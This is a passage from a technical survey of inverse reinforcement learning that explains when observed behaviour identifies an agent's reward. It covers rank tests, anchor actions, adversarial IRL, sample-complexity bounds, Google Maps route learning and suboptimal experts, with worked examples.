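The *rank* of this matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent. Rolland and colleagues prove that the learner can determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1, one less than the number of unknowns, which is 3 here. The rows are not all independent, because subtracting the second from the first gives the same result as subtracting the fourth from the third. Any three of them are independent, so the rank is 3 and the learner can determine the reward up to a constant. The rank test extends to any number of agents.

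Their printed algorithm for computing the reward needs two corrections. It adds the discounted next value and subtracts v(s), when it should do the reverse. It also tries to invert a matrix that has no inverse when the test succeeds, because the constant is still free. Setting one of the values to zero fixes this second problem.

If the agents differ only in their discount factors, the equations for w₁ and w₂ rearrange to

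w₁(s) − w₂(s) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [γ₁w₁(s′) − γ₂w₂(s′)]

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the function in brackets must have the same expected value at the next step whichever action the agent takes. If only constant functions have this property, two discount factors are enough. Rolland and colleagues show that two are not enough if any non-constant function has it.

The three-room corridor meets this condition, but a circle of four rooms with one lever for moving clockwise and one for moving anticlockwise does not. Whatever the agent does in the circle, it is in the first or third room on every other step, so adding 1 to the reward in those two rooms does not change how any agent behaves.

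### A second environment

Rewiring the levers also identifies the reward if the learner can watch a soft agent adapt. With the room reward, the agent now pulls lever 1 with probability 0.289. The two environments give 0.9 − 0.9d = −0.9 + 0.9d, so again d = 1.

Smaller changes may reveal very little. Suppose each lever instead fails one time in ten and leaves the agent where it was. The soft agent then pulls lever 1 with probability 0.709 instead of 0.711. In principle this difference determines d, but an error of 0.002 in the new probability could change the inferred d from 1 to 0 or 2. Cao and colleagues suggest measuring this sensitivity by the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest.

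A change in the discount factor can also cancel a change in the dynamics. If the agent with the failing levers has a discount factor of 10/11 instead of 0.9, its greater patience exactly offsets the delays. It behaves just like the first agent for every d, so the pair is not value-distinguishing.

Rolland and colleagues tried the test on random environments with 18 states and 5 actions. In all 100 runs the rank was 35, as required, and the reward they computed differed from the true one only by a constant. They then used a grid of 100 squares with moves in four directions, where some moves went to a random neighbouring square. The reward depended on the action as well as the square, with a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for down, 10 for left and 0 for up. They compared two agents that had the same discount factor, where 20% of one agent's moves and 40% of the other's went to a random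 neighbouring square. They also compared two agents that differed only in their discount factors. Both pairs reached the rank of 199 required for 100 states, and the method recovered the reward up to a constant.

These experiments used exact policies and transition probabilities, so they confirm the algebra but do not show how much data the method needs. They also required two agents with the same reward. Rolland and colleagues suggest that one could instead observe a single agent in an environment that changes over time, if the agent's reward stays the same and it adapts to each change.

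### A known reward for one action in each state

Economists often have data from only one environment, so they add an assumption about the reward. In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that knowing the reward for one action in each state, called the *anchor action*, is enough to identify the reward. The anchor action can differ between states.

Kang gives a short proof. Let a₀ be the anchor action in state s. The formula for a soft agent's reward rearranges to

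v(s) = [r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s)] + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a₀) v(s′)

The learner knows everything in the square brackets, so this is the Bellman expectation equation for an imaginary agent that always takes the anchor action and receives the bracketed quantity as its reward. The equation has exactly one solution, so the constant is determined too. Substituting the resulting values into the reward formula gives the reward for every other action.

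Suppose the learner knows that lever 2 gives 0 in A and 1 in B. Since −log 0.289 = 1.241,

v(A) = 1.241 + 0.9v(A), so v(A) = 12.41

v(B) = 1 + 1.241 + 0.9 × 12.41 = 13.41

Hence d = 1, and the formula returns 0 and 1 for lever 1 as well.

Suppose the learner wrongly assumes that lever 2 gives 0 in both rooms. Both values are then 12.41, so d = 0. The learner infers a reward of 0.9 for lever 1 and 0 for lever 2, which is the lever reward plus a constant. This inferred reward reproduces the observed policy perfectly but fails when someone rewires the levers.

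Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, while Rawat and Rust say that it is "far from innocuous". Both are right, because any policy with positive probabilities fits any choice of anchor rewards. The data therefore can't contradict the assumption, even when the anchor rewards are wrong, and the learner has to justify them by other means. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* gives the example of an outside option whose immediate reward can reasonably be assumed to be zero. It also generalises the method to require only the average reward in each state under some reference policy. The anchor is the special case where the reference policy always takes the anchor action.

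Rust's bus-engine study shows where such an assumption can come from. Each month, the superintendent decides whether to replace a bus's engine. The state is the mileage since the last replacement. The cost of running an engine may rise with its mileage. Replacing it costs the same at any mileage, and the bus then runs like one with a new engine.

Rust estimated the replacement cost along with the running costs, although Kang describes replacement as the anchor action, with a cost that the model specifies in advance. Rust could do this because the learner can determine the reward up to a constant if the anchor reward is the same in every state, even if the learner doesn't know what it is. If the learner's guess for it is too high by x, every value is too high by x/(1 − γ) and every inferred reward is too high by x, so the differences between rewards are still correct. The replacement cost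 is one of these differences, the reward for keeping an engine with no mileage minus the reward for replacing it.

The assumption that replacement costs the same at every mileage could still be wrong. If worn engines sold for less as scrap, replacement would cost more at high mileage, and the method would give a wrong estimate of how running costs rise with mileage.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

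If the learner knows that the reward depends only on the room, then r(s,1) = r(s,2). In the two rooms this means 0.9 − 0.9d = 0, so d = 1, and one soft agent in one environment is enough to identify the reward. For a strict maximiser, the same restriction implies only that R(B) is at least R(A).

In general, the values must satisfy

log π(a|s) − log π(a′|s) = γ Σ_s′ [P(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a′)] v(s′)

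for every state and every pair of actions. Cao and colleagues prove that the solution is unique up to a constant exactly when only constant functions have the same expected next value under every action. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is also the condition for two discount factors to identify a general reward.

Unlike the anchor assumption, the assumption that the reward depends only on the state can conflict with the data, because there are usually more equations than unknown values. In the two-room example, it requires the agent to pull lever 1 with the same probability in A as in B. Suppose the agent receives the room reward but also loses 0.5 for pulling lever 2 in B, where the lever is stiff. It is then less likely to pull lever 2 in B than in A, so no state-only reward fits. Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares solution in such cases, which keeps the reward's dependence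 on the action small.

However, a wrong assumption can pass this check. If lever 2 is equally stiff in both rooms, the soft agent prefers lever 1 by 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 in each room. A state-only reward then fits perfectly with d = 1.4/0.9 = 1.56, so the learner overestimates the agent's preference for B by more than half.

When transitions are deterministic, the uniqueness condition can be checked by drawing links between states. Two states are linked if there is a state from which the agent can reach either one in a single step. The learner can determine a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. In the circle of four rooms, the first room is linked only to the third and the second only to the fourth, so the condition fails. It also fails when there is a lobby that the agent can never re-enter, because a state that no action leads to has no links.

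When transitions are random, Cao and colleagues also require each state to have as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has possible next states. Links between states are not enough on their own. If there is only one action and it can lead to any state, all states are linked, but the agent never makes a choice that could reveal anything about the reward.

### What adversarial IRL recovers

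*Adversarial IRL*, which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine published in 2018, uses the state-only restriction with neural networks. It alternates between training a classifier and training a policy. The classifier learns to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of the learner's current policy, and the policy learns to produce transitions that the classifier attributes to the expert. Each transition gets a score

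f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

and the classifier's estimate of the probability that the expert produced it is exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)), where π is the learner's current policy. The aim is for g to become the reward while h absorbs any potential shaping.

Kang shows that if training succeeds completely, the learner's policy matches the expert's, and the best classifier gives every transition a probability of one half. This requires f(s,a,s′) = log π(a|s). The scores therefore contain only the expert's action probabilities, which the learner could have estimated by counting the expert's actions in each state.

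The method can recover a reward because the form of f is restricted. In the two rooms, the scores for the two levers differ by 0.9[h(B) − h(A)], and the log-probabilities differ by 0.9, so h(B) − h(A) = 1. Lever 1 has the same probability in both rooms, so g(B) − g(A) must also be 1.

Kang proves that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward and g depend only on the state, transitions are deterministic, links connect all the states, and training has reached its exact optimum. If g can depend on the action, then h = 0 and g = log π also fit, and this g only restates the policy.

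Random transitions cause a different problem. If lever 1 sometimes fails, f has a different value for each room the agent might land in, but log π(1|s) is a single number, so no h that varies between rooms can fit exactly. Later versions of the method replace h(s′) with its expected value under an estimated transition model. Kang notes that this makes an exact fit possible, up to errors in the model, but the learner still needs the condition that only constant functions have the same expected next value under every action.

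### A deadline

Behaviour near a deadline can separate immediate rewards from future ones. Suppose a soft agent starts in A, makes exactly two choices and receives nothing afterwards. Its second choice then depends only on the immediate rewards for the two levers. Under the room reward, it pulls each lever with probability one half at that choice, so the learner can infer that the levers' rewards are equal. At the first choice it pulls lever 1 with probability 0.711, because being in B for the last step is worth 1 more than being in A. An agent with the lever reward would pull lever 1 with probability 0.711 both times.

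The argument assumes the reward is the same at both steps. If it could change over time, the learner could again choose any values for each step and find a reward to match. The learner must also know what the agent receives for ending in each room, since an agent that cared where it ended up would not be indifferent at the second choice. The policy now depends on the time left, so the learner needs many short records instead of one long one.

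Kuno Kim and colleagues published an identification result of this kind for deterministic environments in 2021. Cao and colleagues extended it to random transitions and any known final reward, and proved that two conditions are sufficient. The agent must have a chance of being in any state when it makes its last choice, and different sequences of actions must produce n linearly independent lists of expected discounted visits to the states. In the two rooms, pulling lever 1 first gives one visit to A and 0.9 to B, and pulling lever 2 first gives 1.9 to A and none to B. These lists are independent, so two choices are enough.

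In a deterministic environment, the required number of choices depends on the loops that start and end at the agent's starting state. If the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every other state within k steps, k + 1 choices are enough. For the corridor with a start in room 1, that is three choices. If the agent can't stay in its starting state, it needs two loops whose lengths R and R′ have no common factor greater than 1, and k + RR′ choices are then enough.

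Cao and colleagues give an example with three states, where A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. The loops from A have lengths 2 and 3, so the bound is 1 + 6 = 7, but five choices are enough to give three independent lists. In the circle of four rooms, every loop has an even length, and no deadline helps identify the reward.

### Environments that the observer designs

The identification results so far have relied on soft agents. Each choice by a strict maximiser reveals only which option it prefers, but an observer who can design new environments can use many such choices to measure a reward.

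Suppose the learner knows that the reward in room 2, R₂, lies between those of rooms 1 and 3, which it sets to 0 and 1. It builds a lobby with two levers, each of which sends the agent to a room where it stays forever. The first lever leads to room 2. The second leads to room 3 with probability p and otherwise to room 1. An agent that maximises expected return chooses the second lever if p is greater than R₂ and the first if p is smaller. If the learner starts with p = 0.5 and always sets p to the midpoint of the remaining range for R₂, each choice halves that range, and ten choices determine R₂ to within 0.001.

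The learner had to choose the values 0 and 1 itself, because a strict maximiser makes the same choices when a constant is added to every reward or every reward is multiplied by a positive number. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied this kind of experiment in 2016. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed that suitably chosen environments reveal a state-only reward up to a shift and a change of scale. Rolland and colleagues mention only the shift, which is correct only if some convention fixes the scale.

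This approach requires far more control than an observer usually has. An economist, for example, can't change the car market ten times to measure one preference. The agent must also understand each new environment well enough to choose optimally in it.

### Variables that the agent cannot influence

Some rewards remain ambiguous no matter how many agents the learner observes. Suppose the state in the two-room example also includes the weather, which is equally likely to be sunny or rainy each day. Adding 1 to every reward on sunny days makes the agent better off on those days but doesn't affect which lever it chooses, because no lever changes the weather.

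This change is an example of potential shaping. The potential is the number of discounted sunny days an agent expects, which with γ = 0.9 is 5.5 if today is sunny and 4.5 if it is rainy. An agent with another discount factor or another climate has a different potential, but the change to the reward is the same, so no collection of agents can reveal it. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any *exogenous* variable, one whose next value depends only on its current value. Such variables are common in economics, where a firm can't control overall demand or the stock market.

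Rolland and colleagues illustrate the result with a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest. The state combines 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity, and productivity changes at random whatever the firm does. They observed two firms whose productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. The test requires a rank of 799, but the rank was 552, so 248 of the 800 unknown values remained free instead of one.

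Stronger assumptions about the reward solved the problem. The firm's true reward is its sales, plus its capital after depreciation, minus its investment. When Rolland and colleagues assumed the reward was a weighted sum of these quantities with unknown weights, the corresponding matrix had rank 803, the highest possible. The learner could then recover the reward exactly, including the constant, because no weighted sum of the three quantities is the same for every state and action.

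### When an unidentified reward is good enough

The ambiguity about sunny days doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict which lever the agent will pull, even in a place with different weather. Rolland and colleagues use this idea in a second rank test. Suppose the learner has observed agents in two environments and wants to use the inferred reward in a third. Adding a hypothetical agent in the third environment introduces n unknown values into the equations. If the rank also rises by exactly n, the learner would gain no further information about the reward by observing that agent, and every reward that fits the first two agents leads to the same behaviour in the third environment. If the rank rises by more than n, at least one of the rewards that fit leads to the wrong behaviour there.

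The two firms passed this test for a third firm whose shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6, much larger than either of theirs. The learner could therefore predict the third firm's behaviour without identifying the reward.

A second experiment added wind to the 100-square grid. At each step the wind also pushes the agent one square in a random direction. The state includes the current wind direction, which gives 400 states. Observing agents under different wind distributions narrowed down the reward, but agents beyond the fourth did not narrow it further. A reward that fitted all four agents also produced the optimal policy under other wind distributions. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of agents needed is related to the number of wind directions, which is also four.

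Observing an agent's behavior under two discount factors is not always enough to predict its behavior under a third. Rolland and colleagues prove that it is enough if the environment has one action that commutes with every other, meaning that the order in which the agent takes the two actions doesn't affect its probability of ending up in each state. They also give a counterexample with three states and two actions, in which the agent's chance of landing in one of the states depends on its current state but not on its choice of action.

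*Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, gives a general rule for such cases. An ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if all the rewards that the data can't distinguish lead to the same result. One should therefore choose the use before deciding how much evidence to collect.

Even data from a single soft agent in one environment can support some predictions about changed circumstances. Suppose a tax takes 1 from the agent's reward each time it pulls lever 1. With the room reward, lever 1 is then worth −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 compared with lever 2. With the lever reward, the difference is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Under both rewards, the probability of pulling lever 1 falls from 0.711 to 0.475. The tax doesn't affect where the levers lead, so two rewards that differ by potential shaping still differ by the same shaping afterwards. The same reasoning applies to a ban on one of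 several actions. Rawat and Rust cite economic research that identifies further predictions of this kind.

The table shows which ambiguities can change predictions of an agent's behaviour.

| Undetected change to the reward | Someone bans an action | Someone taxes an action by a known amount | Someone changes where actions lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant to every reward | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
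| Multiplying every reward by a positive number (strict maximiser) | Harmless | Can matter | Harmless |
| Potential shaping | Harmless | Harmless | Can matter |
| Adding a constant on sunny days | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless unless an action can now affect the weather |
| Changing r(s,a,s′) but not its average over next states | Harmless | Harmless | Can matter |

The first row assumes that the process never ends. If a new environment lets the agent stop and receive no further reward, the constant matters as well. An agent that gets 0 in A and 1 in B never gains by stopping. Subtracting 2 from every reward gives −2 in A and −1 in B, and an agent maximising these rewards would stop at once.

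## When the observed behaviour is sampled or imperfect

The results so far assume that the expert's policy and the transition probabilities are known exactly. In practice, the learner estimates both from finite data, and the expert makes mistakes.

### How estimation errors reach the reward

Every feasible reward has the form r = V − γPV − ξ, where V gives the expert's values and ξ the penalties on actions it doesn't take. Suppose the learner has an estimate P̂ of the transition probabilities. Putting P̂ into the formula with the same V and ξ gives a reward r̂ that is feasible in the estimated environment. It differs from the true reward by

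r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) = γ Σ_s′ [P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)] V(s′)

In the two rooms with the worn lever, which slips one time in ten, V(A) = 8.90 and V(B) = 10. If the learner sees the lever work 84 times in 100 pulls from A, it estimates P(B|A,1) as 0.84 instead of 0.9. It then calculates the reward for that pull as 0.9 × 0.06 × 1.10 = 0.059 instead of 0.

Lindner and colleagues bound this kind of error by summing V(s′)|P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)| over the next states. With the discount included, their sum is 1.02 in the example, about 17 times the actual error. The errors in the probabilities sum to zero, so only the difference between the rooms' values affects the reward, but the bound uses the full values. This is one reason theoretical sample sizes are often far larger than a practical problem requires.

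One visit to a state reveals a deterministic expert's action there. If the expert randomises, a small error in the estimated policy can give the learner the wrong set of rewards. Suppose an expert that takes only optimal actions pulls lever 2 in state A once in 100 times. Levers 1 and 2 must then be equally good there. The learner has a 61 per cent chance of seeing only lever 1 in 50 pulls, and it will then accept rewards that penalise lever 2 by any amount. Lindner and colleagues' printed bound multiplies the size of that penalty by the error in lever 2's estimated probability, which is only 0.01 here. This is correct when the true and estimated policies are both deterministic, but not in this case.

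An error in the reward does not always harm a policy planned with it. Let π̂ be optimal for r̂ and π* for r. Since π̂ does at least as well as π* under r̂, its loss under the true reward is at most

Σ_s,a [visits of π* to (s,a) − visits of π̂ to (s,a)] × [r(s,a) − r̂(s,a)]

where visits are discounted. An error in a state that neither policy visits costs nothing.

### How much data is enough

The simplest case gives the learner a simulator that it can start in any state with any action, and an expert that it can question anywhere. Lindner and colleagues study problems with a deadline after H steps, S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and R. They require the estimated feasible set to be accurate in two ways: every true candidate must have a close match in the estimated set, and every estimated candidate must have a close match in the true one. "Close" means that the two rewards lead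 to policies whose values differ by at most ε. Sampling every state, action and time step equally often achieves this with a number of samples of order

H⁵R²SA/ε²

ignoring logarithms. Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as many samples. One factor of H disappears if the reward stays the same over time. The corresponding bound for discounted problems, by Metelli and colleagues, grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, so it is 10,000 times larger at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.9.

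Without a simulator, the learner has to reach a state before it can learn anything there. Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, AceIRL, keeps a confidence interval for the reward of each state-action pair, whose width shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits. It plans a route through the most uncertain pairs, follows it, updates the intervals and repeats. A refined version ignores regions that no plausibly optimal policy would visit. In the worst case, AceIRL needs about as many samples as methods that use a simulator, and it needs fewer when the best actions are clearly better than the others. In simulations, it did significantly better than simpler exploration strategies.

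### Logs with missing states and actions

Often the learner has only a log and can't explore. If the log misses some state-action pairs, even infinite data doesn't determine the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues therefore propose estimating two other sets. The inner set contains the rewards that are feasible whatever the missing transitions are, and the outer set contains those that are feasible for at least one possible version of the missing transitions.

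The three-room corridor shows how much the two sets can differ. The expert starts in room 1 and always moves right, so the learner has never seen what "left" does. The rewards considered here depend only on the room. If "left" led from room 1 straight to room 3, the expert's choice would be optimal only if R₂ ≥ R₃. If it led from room 3 to room 2, staying in room 3 would be optimal only if R₃ ≥ R₂. A reward that is certain to be feasible must therefore be the same in both rooms the expert chose to enter (R₂ = R₃), with R₁ no higher, which excludes the natural explanation (0, 0, 1). The outer set contains every state-only reward, because "left" might do exactly what "right" does.

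The inner set contains more rewards when they can depend on the action. The learner can keep a reward of 1 for room 3 and 0 for the others if it also subtracts at least 0.9 for pressing "left" in room 1, which is enough to outweigh the best place that button could lead. But the learner needs that penalty because it doesn't know where the button leads, not because of anything the expert did. A better remedy is a second log from someone who behaves differently. Lazzati and colleagues allow for one, and it need not come from an expert because it only has to show where the other actions lead.

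With a finite log, even the inner and outer sets are uncertain. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm PIRLO shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer one so that, with high probability, the true feasible set lies between them. PIRLO needs more data than their plain estimator, IRLO, but it lets a user check a proposed reward against the two sets and classify it as feasible, infeasible or undecided.

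### From membership to degree of fit

A feasible set does not distinguish between the rewards outside it. Suppose the expert in the two rooms starts in A and always pulls lever 1. Neither (R(A), R(B)) = (1, 0.99) nor (1, 0) is feasible, because staying in A is optimal under both. The expert could have got 10 under either reward, but it gets 9.91 under the first and 1 under the second.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, use this shortfall as a measure of fit. A reward's compatibility depends on

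J*(r) − J^E(r)

where J* is the highest expected return under r and J^E is the expert's. The shortfalls here are 0.09 and 9, and feasible rewards have a shortfall of 0. The learner explores the environment until it can plan well for any reward. It can then take a candidate, compute the best return, subtract the expert's estimated return and compare the result with a threshold.

The change matters most in large problems. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the feasible set can't be learned efficiently when there are very many states, even in *linear MDPs*, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. Compatibility can be. Their bounds on the data needed to estimate the transitions, ignoring logarithms, are:

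| Setting | Order of the number of samples |
|---|---|
| Small MDP, learner explores | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Linear MDP, learner explores | H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Small MDP, fixed log | H⁴ log(1/δ)(S + log(1/δ))/(ε²d_min) |

Here δ is the permitted probability of failure, and d_min measures how well the log covers the environment. The number of states doesn't appear in the second row.

However, the shortfall depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing (1, 0) by 100 gives (0.01, 0), whose shortfall is 0.09, the same as for (1, 0.99). A reward of zero everywhere has no shortfall. A small shortfall is therefore informative only when the candidate rewards have comparable ranges.

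### The bias from squaring a Bellman error

With many states, the learner usually represents Q by a neural network and adjusts it until the Bellman equation holds as nearly as possible. For a soft agent with τ = 1, let V_Q(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)). If the log shows action a in state s followed by s′, the observed error is

X = r(s,a) + γV_Q(s′) − Q(s,a)

Here r(s,a) is known, because the learner uses only anchor actions, whose rewards it assumes. Averaged over s′, X equals the true Bellman error. Its square does not average to the square of the true error, because the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance. As Kang shows,

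E[X²] = (true Bellman error)² + γ² Var[V_Q(s′)]

The extra term depends on Q, so minimising the average of X² favours functions that give all possible next states similar values. Suppose a lever leads to room A or room B with equal probability. Room A gives a reward of 1, room B gives 0, and the process then ends. The correct values of the rooms are 1 and 0. With γ = 0.9 and unlimited data, minimising the squared errors over all the observed transitions gives 0.78 and 0.22 instead. Moving the two values closer together reduces the squared error for the lever by more than it increases the squared error for the rooms.

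Two independent next states from the same state and action would remove the bias, since the product of two independent errors averages to the square of the true error. *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also uses a second sample for this purpose, but notes that most systems can't supply one without a simulator or a way to return to an earlier state.

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, remove the bias with a second function instead of a second sample. The function ζ(s,a) learns to predict V_Q(s′), and its average squared prediction error is smallest when it equals the variance. The learner therefore subtracts that error:

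(true Bellman error)² = max over ζ of E[ X² − γ²(V_Q(s′) − ζ(s,a))² ]

In the example, the best prediction is halfway between the two rooms' values, so the subtraction cancels the variance exactly and the minimum moves back to 1 and 0. The full method alternates between improving ζ and improving Q. It chooses Q to make the observed actions probable and to satisfy the Bellman equation at the anchor actions, without explicitly estimating the transition probabilities. Kang and colleagues prove that the alternation converges to the best solution even though the problem isn't convex. In simulations of Rust's bus-engine problem, including a version with a very large state space, the method matched or beat existing ones.

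A small Bellman error can still leave a large error in the values. As a partial remedy, Rawat and Rust mention subtracting the Bellman error at one reference state from the error at every other state. Adding a constant to all values then has no effect on the objective, and the fit concentrates on the differences in value that determine choices.

### Rates for soft agents

The error in Kang and colleagues' estimate of the parameters of Q shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N observed transitions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the min-max form of maximum-causal-entropy IRL, with rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The squared error in their estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n trajectories, so the error itself shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In both cases, halving the error in the parameters takes about four times as much data.

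The new part of the result is that the divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectories also falls as 1/n, whereas earlier guarantees for IRL gave 1/√n. The result doesn't require the expert to visit every state. It also holds when no reward in the chosen class fits the expert exactly, though the learner then approaches only the best available fit. A lower bound shows that, in deterministic environments, no method can improve the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors. The error measure barely counts changes in the reward that hardly affect behaviour, so the guarantee allows large errors in those directions.

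In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) cover the case of one long record, in which successive observations depend on each other. They first estimate the policy, then use least squares to select one reward from the family that fits it, and they give error bounds for both steps. They note that the selected reward is a representative of the family and need not be the agent's own.

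### Route choice in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), by Matt Barnes and colleagues, is the study mentioned in the first section. It treats each road segment as a state and each turn as an action, and the process ends at the traveller's destination. It divides the road network, which has about 200 million states, into regions and trains a separate reward for each, using 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation.

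The final reward has 360 million parameters. Most come from a component that gives every road segment its own adjustable reward, with a penalty that keeps most adjustments at zero. A neural network adds a reward based on features such as travel time, distance and road surface.

The reported gains of 16 per cent for driving and 24 per cent for two-wheelers are relative increases in the share of recommended routes that exactly matched the route the traveller took. For driving worldwide, the share rose to 49.6 per cent, from 42.8 per cent when the recommendation was the fastest route adjusted by hand-tuned penalties. The next table gives the shares in nine test cities.

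| Source of the route | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned weights on the features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Learned reward for each road segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Learned segment rewards and neural network | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The last three rows use the researchers' own algorithm. It beat the next-best IRL method by only 0.4 per cent for driving and 0.2 per cent for two-wheelers, so most of the improvement came from the richer reward.

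Exact matches measure how well the system predicts travellers' routes, not whether travellers were happier with their routes or arrived sooner. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, and some were presumably following the app's own suggestions. Part of the learned reward corrected a map error rather than reflecting a preference. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the system learned a large bonus for driving through the gate, which improved the routes. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that noisy and suboptimal trips also lead the system to learn rewards that travellers don't have.

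### Experts with a known loss

So far the expert has been optimal or has followed the soft model exactly. A weaker assumption is that it falls short of the best possible return by at most a known amount. The learner then replaces the condition that no advantage is positive with

J*(r) − J^E(r) ≤ U

If the agent may fall short of the optimal value, more rewards are consistent with its behaviour than if it must be optimal. Knowing a *minimum* for this loss rules some of them out. Suppose an agent starts in A, always pulls lever 2, and is known to lose at least 1 in value by doing so. With a state-only reward, it could have gained 9[R(B) − R(A)] by pulling lever 1, so R(B) must exceed R(A) by at least 1/9. The minimum loss also rules out constant rewards, which optimal behaviour can't do because every policy is optimal under them.

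Data from imperfect agents can also supplement data from an optimal one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a racing team that has records of professional drivers, test drivers and beginners. By the performance-difference identity, an imperfect agent's loss equals the sum of the penalties ξ(s,a) on its actions, each weighted by the agent's discounted visits to that state-action pair. A known limit on the loss therefore imposes linear constraints on the penalties.

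In the two rooms, suppose the first expert always pulls lever 1, and a second agent tosses a coin and loses at most 4.5 from either room. The penalties must then satisfy

5.5ξ(A,2) + 4.5ξ(B,2) ≤ 9

4.5ξ(A,2) + 5.5ξ(B,2) ≤ 9

With the second agent, neither penalty can exceed 1.64, whereas without it they had no upper limit. However, the inequalities don't include the values V(A) and V(B). The room reward and the lever reward both have penalties of 0.9, so the learner still can't tell them apart.

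Poiani and colleagues note that an additional agent helps only if it takes actions that the optimal expert avoids and its permitted loss is small enough to rule out some reward functions. An additional agent also gives the learner more to estimate, and they prove that the problem is statistically harder with several experts than with one.

### Learning without an optimal expert

Kim and colleagues do not assume that the expert is optimal. For each demonstrator, they find the rewards under which its loss stays within a stated limit, and they keep only the rewards that meet this condition for every demonstrator. Suppose one demonstrator in the two rooms starts in A, pulls lever 1 nine times out of ten, and has a loss limit of 0.9. If rewards depend only on the room and lie between 0 and 1, R(B) − R(A) could be anything from −1 to 1 before the demonstration. If A had the higher reward, this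 behaviour would lose 8.1 times the difference, so R(B) − R(A) must be at least −0.11.

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of remaining rewards, and is sure to shrink it if the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to its declared loss, on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator tried. Kim and colleagues also bound how suboptimal the true best policy can be under any reward that remains. One bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small declared loss. The other requires demonstrators varied enough that, under every seriously wrong reward, at least one of them would exceed its declared loss, but none of them has to be close to optimal.

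They compare this with two methods that combine all demonstrations in a single objective, one based on maximum entropy and one on ranking the demonstrators. Each can return a reward under which the best policy is clearly suboptimal, even when the data make the first bound arbitrarily close to zero. Experiments on a grid and on fine-tuning language models agreed with the theory.

The guarantees depend on the declared limits on the losses. If a limit is too low, the learner may exclude the true reward. The limits are hard to set correctly because losses are measured in units of the reward that the learner is trying to find. In the racing example, lap times might supply the information needed to set them, but only if the drivers care about nothing else.

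### When a shorter horizon helps

A learner can sometimes imitate the expert better by assuming that it looks less far ahead than it does. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner use a discount factor γ̂ below the true γ₀, both to infer the reward and to plan with it. They measure the resulting policy by how far its value falls below the expert's, under the true reward and discount factor. With N observed state-action pairs and rewards of at most R, their bound on this loss is

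2R/(1 − γ̂)² × √(L/2N) + R(γ₀ − γ̂)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))

where L is the logarithm of a measure of how many policies the learner must choose between. The first term reflects the lack of data and grows with the assumed horizon. The second is the cost of planning too short-sightedly, which falls to zero when γ̂ = γ₀.

Writing h = 1/(1 − γ̂) for the assumed horizon and h₀ for the true one turns the bound into

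R × [2h²√(L/2N) + h₀ − h]

If L is fixed, the bound is smallest at an assumed horizon of h = ¼√(2N/L), as long as that lies between 1 and h₀. With 25 states, four actions and 95 per cent confidence, L is about 40 if every deterministic policy is possible. For a true horizon of ten steps (γ₀ = 0.9), the best assumed horizon is 1.8 steps with 1,000 observations, 5.6 with 10,000 and the full ten with about 32,000. Because these figures minimise an upper bound, they indicate that the best horizon grows with the number of observations, but the exact values may not be optimal.

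Xu and colleagues also argue that L grows with γ̂, because a longer horizon makes more policies optimal for some reward. This can't be true for the class they define, because its rewards may depend on the action. A reward of 1 for the action a policy chooses and 0 for every other action makes any deterministic policy optimal at every discount factor. The argument can hold for more restricted rewards, and the trade-off above doesn't depend on it. In experiments on four tasks, Xu and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the discount factor together with the reward, and the results supported the idea that an intermediate horizon works best when data are scarce.

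In research on Google Maps, the most accurate routes came from a model in which travellers choose among all routes at random for ten steps and take the single best route from there on. This model also trained 70 per cent faster than the standard maximum-entropy method. The researchers suggest that people may plan this way, in which case the shorter horizon would describe the agent better rather than protect against scarce data.

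### Can behaviour separate rewards from errors?

All these methods assume something about how the agent errs. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that one cannot also learn this from behaviour without assumptions that no observation can supply.

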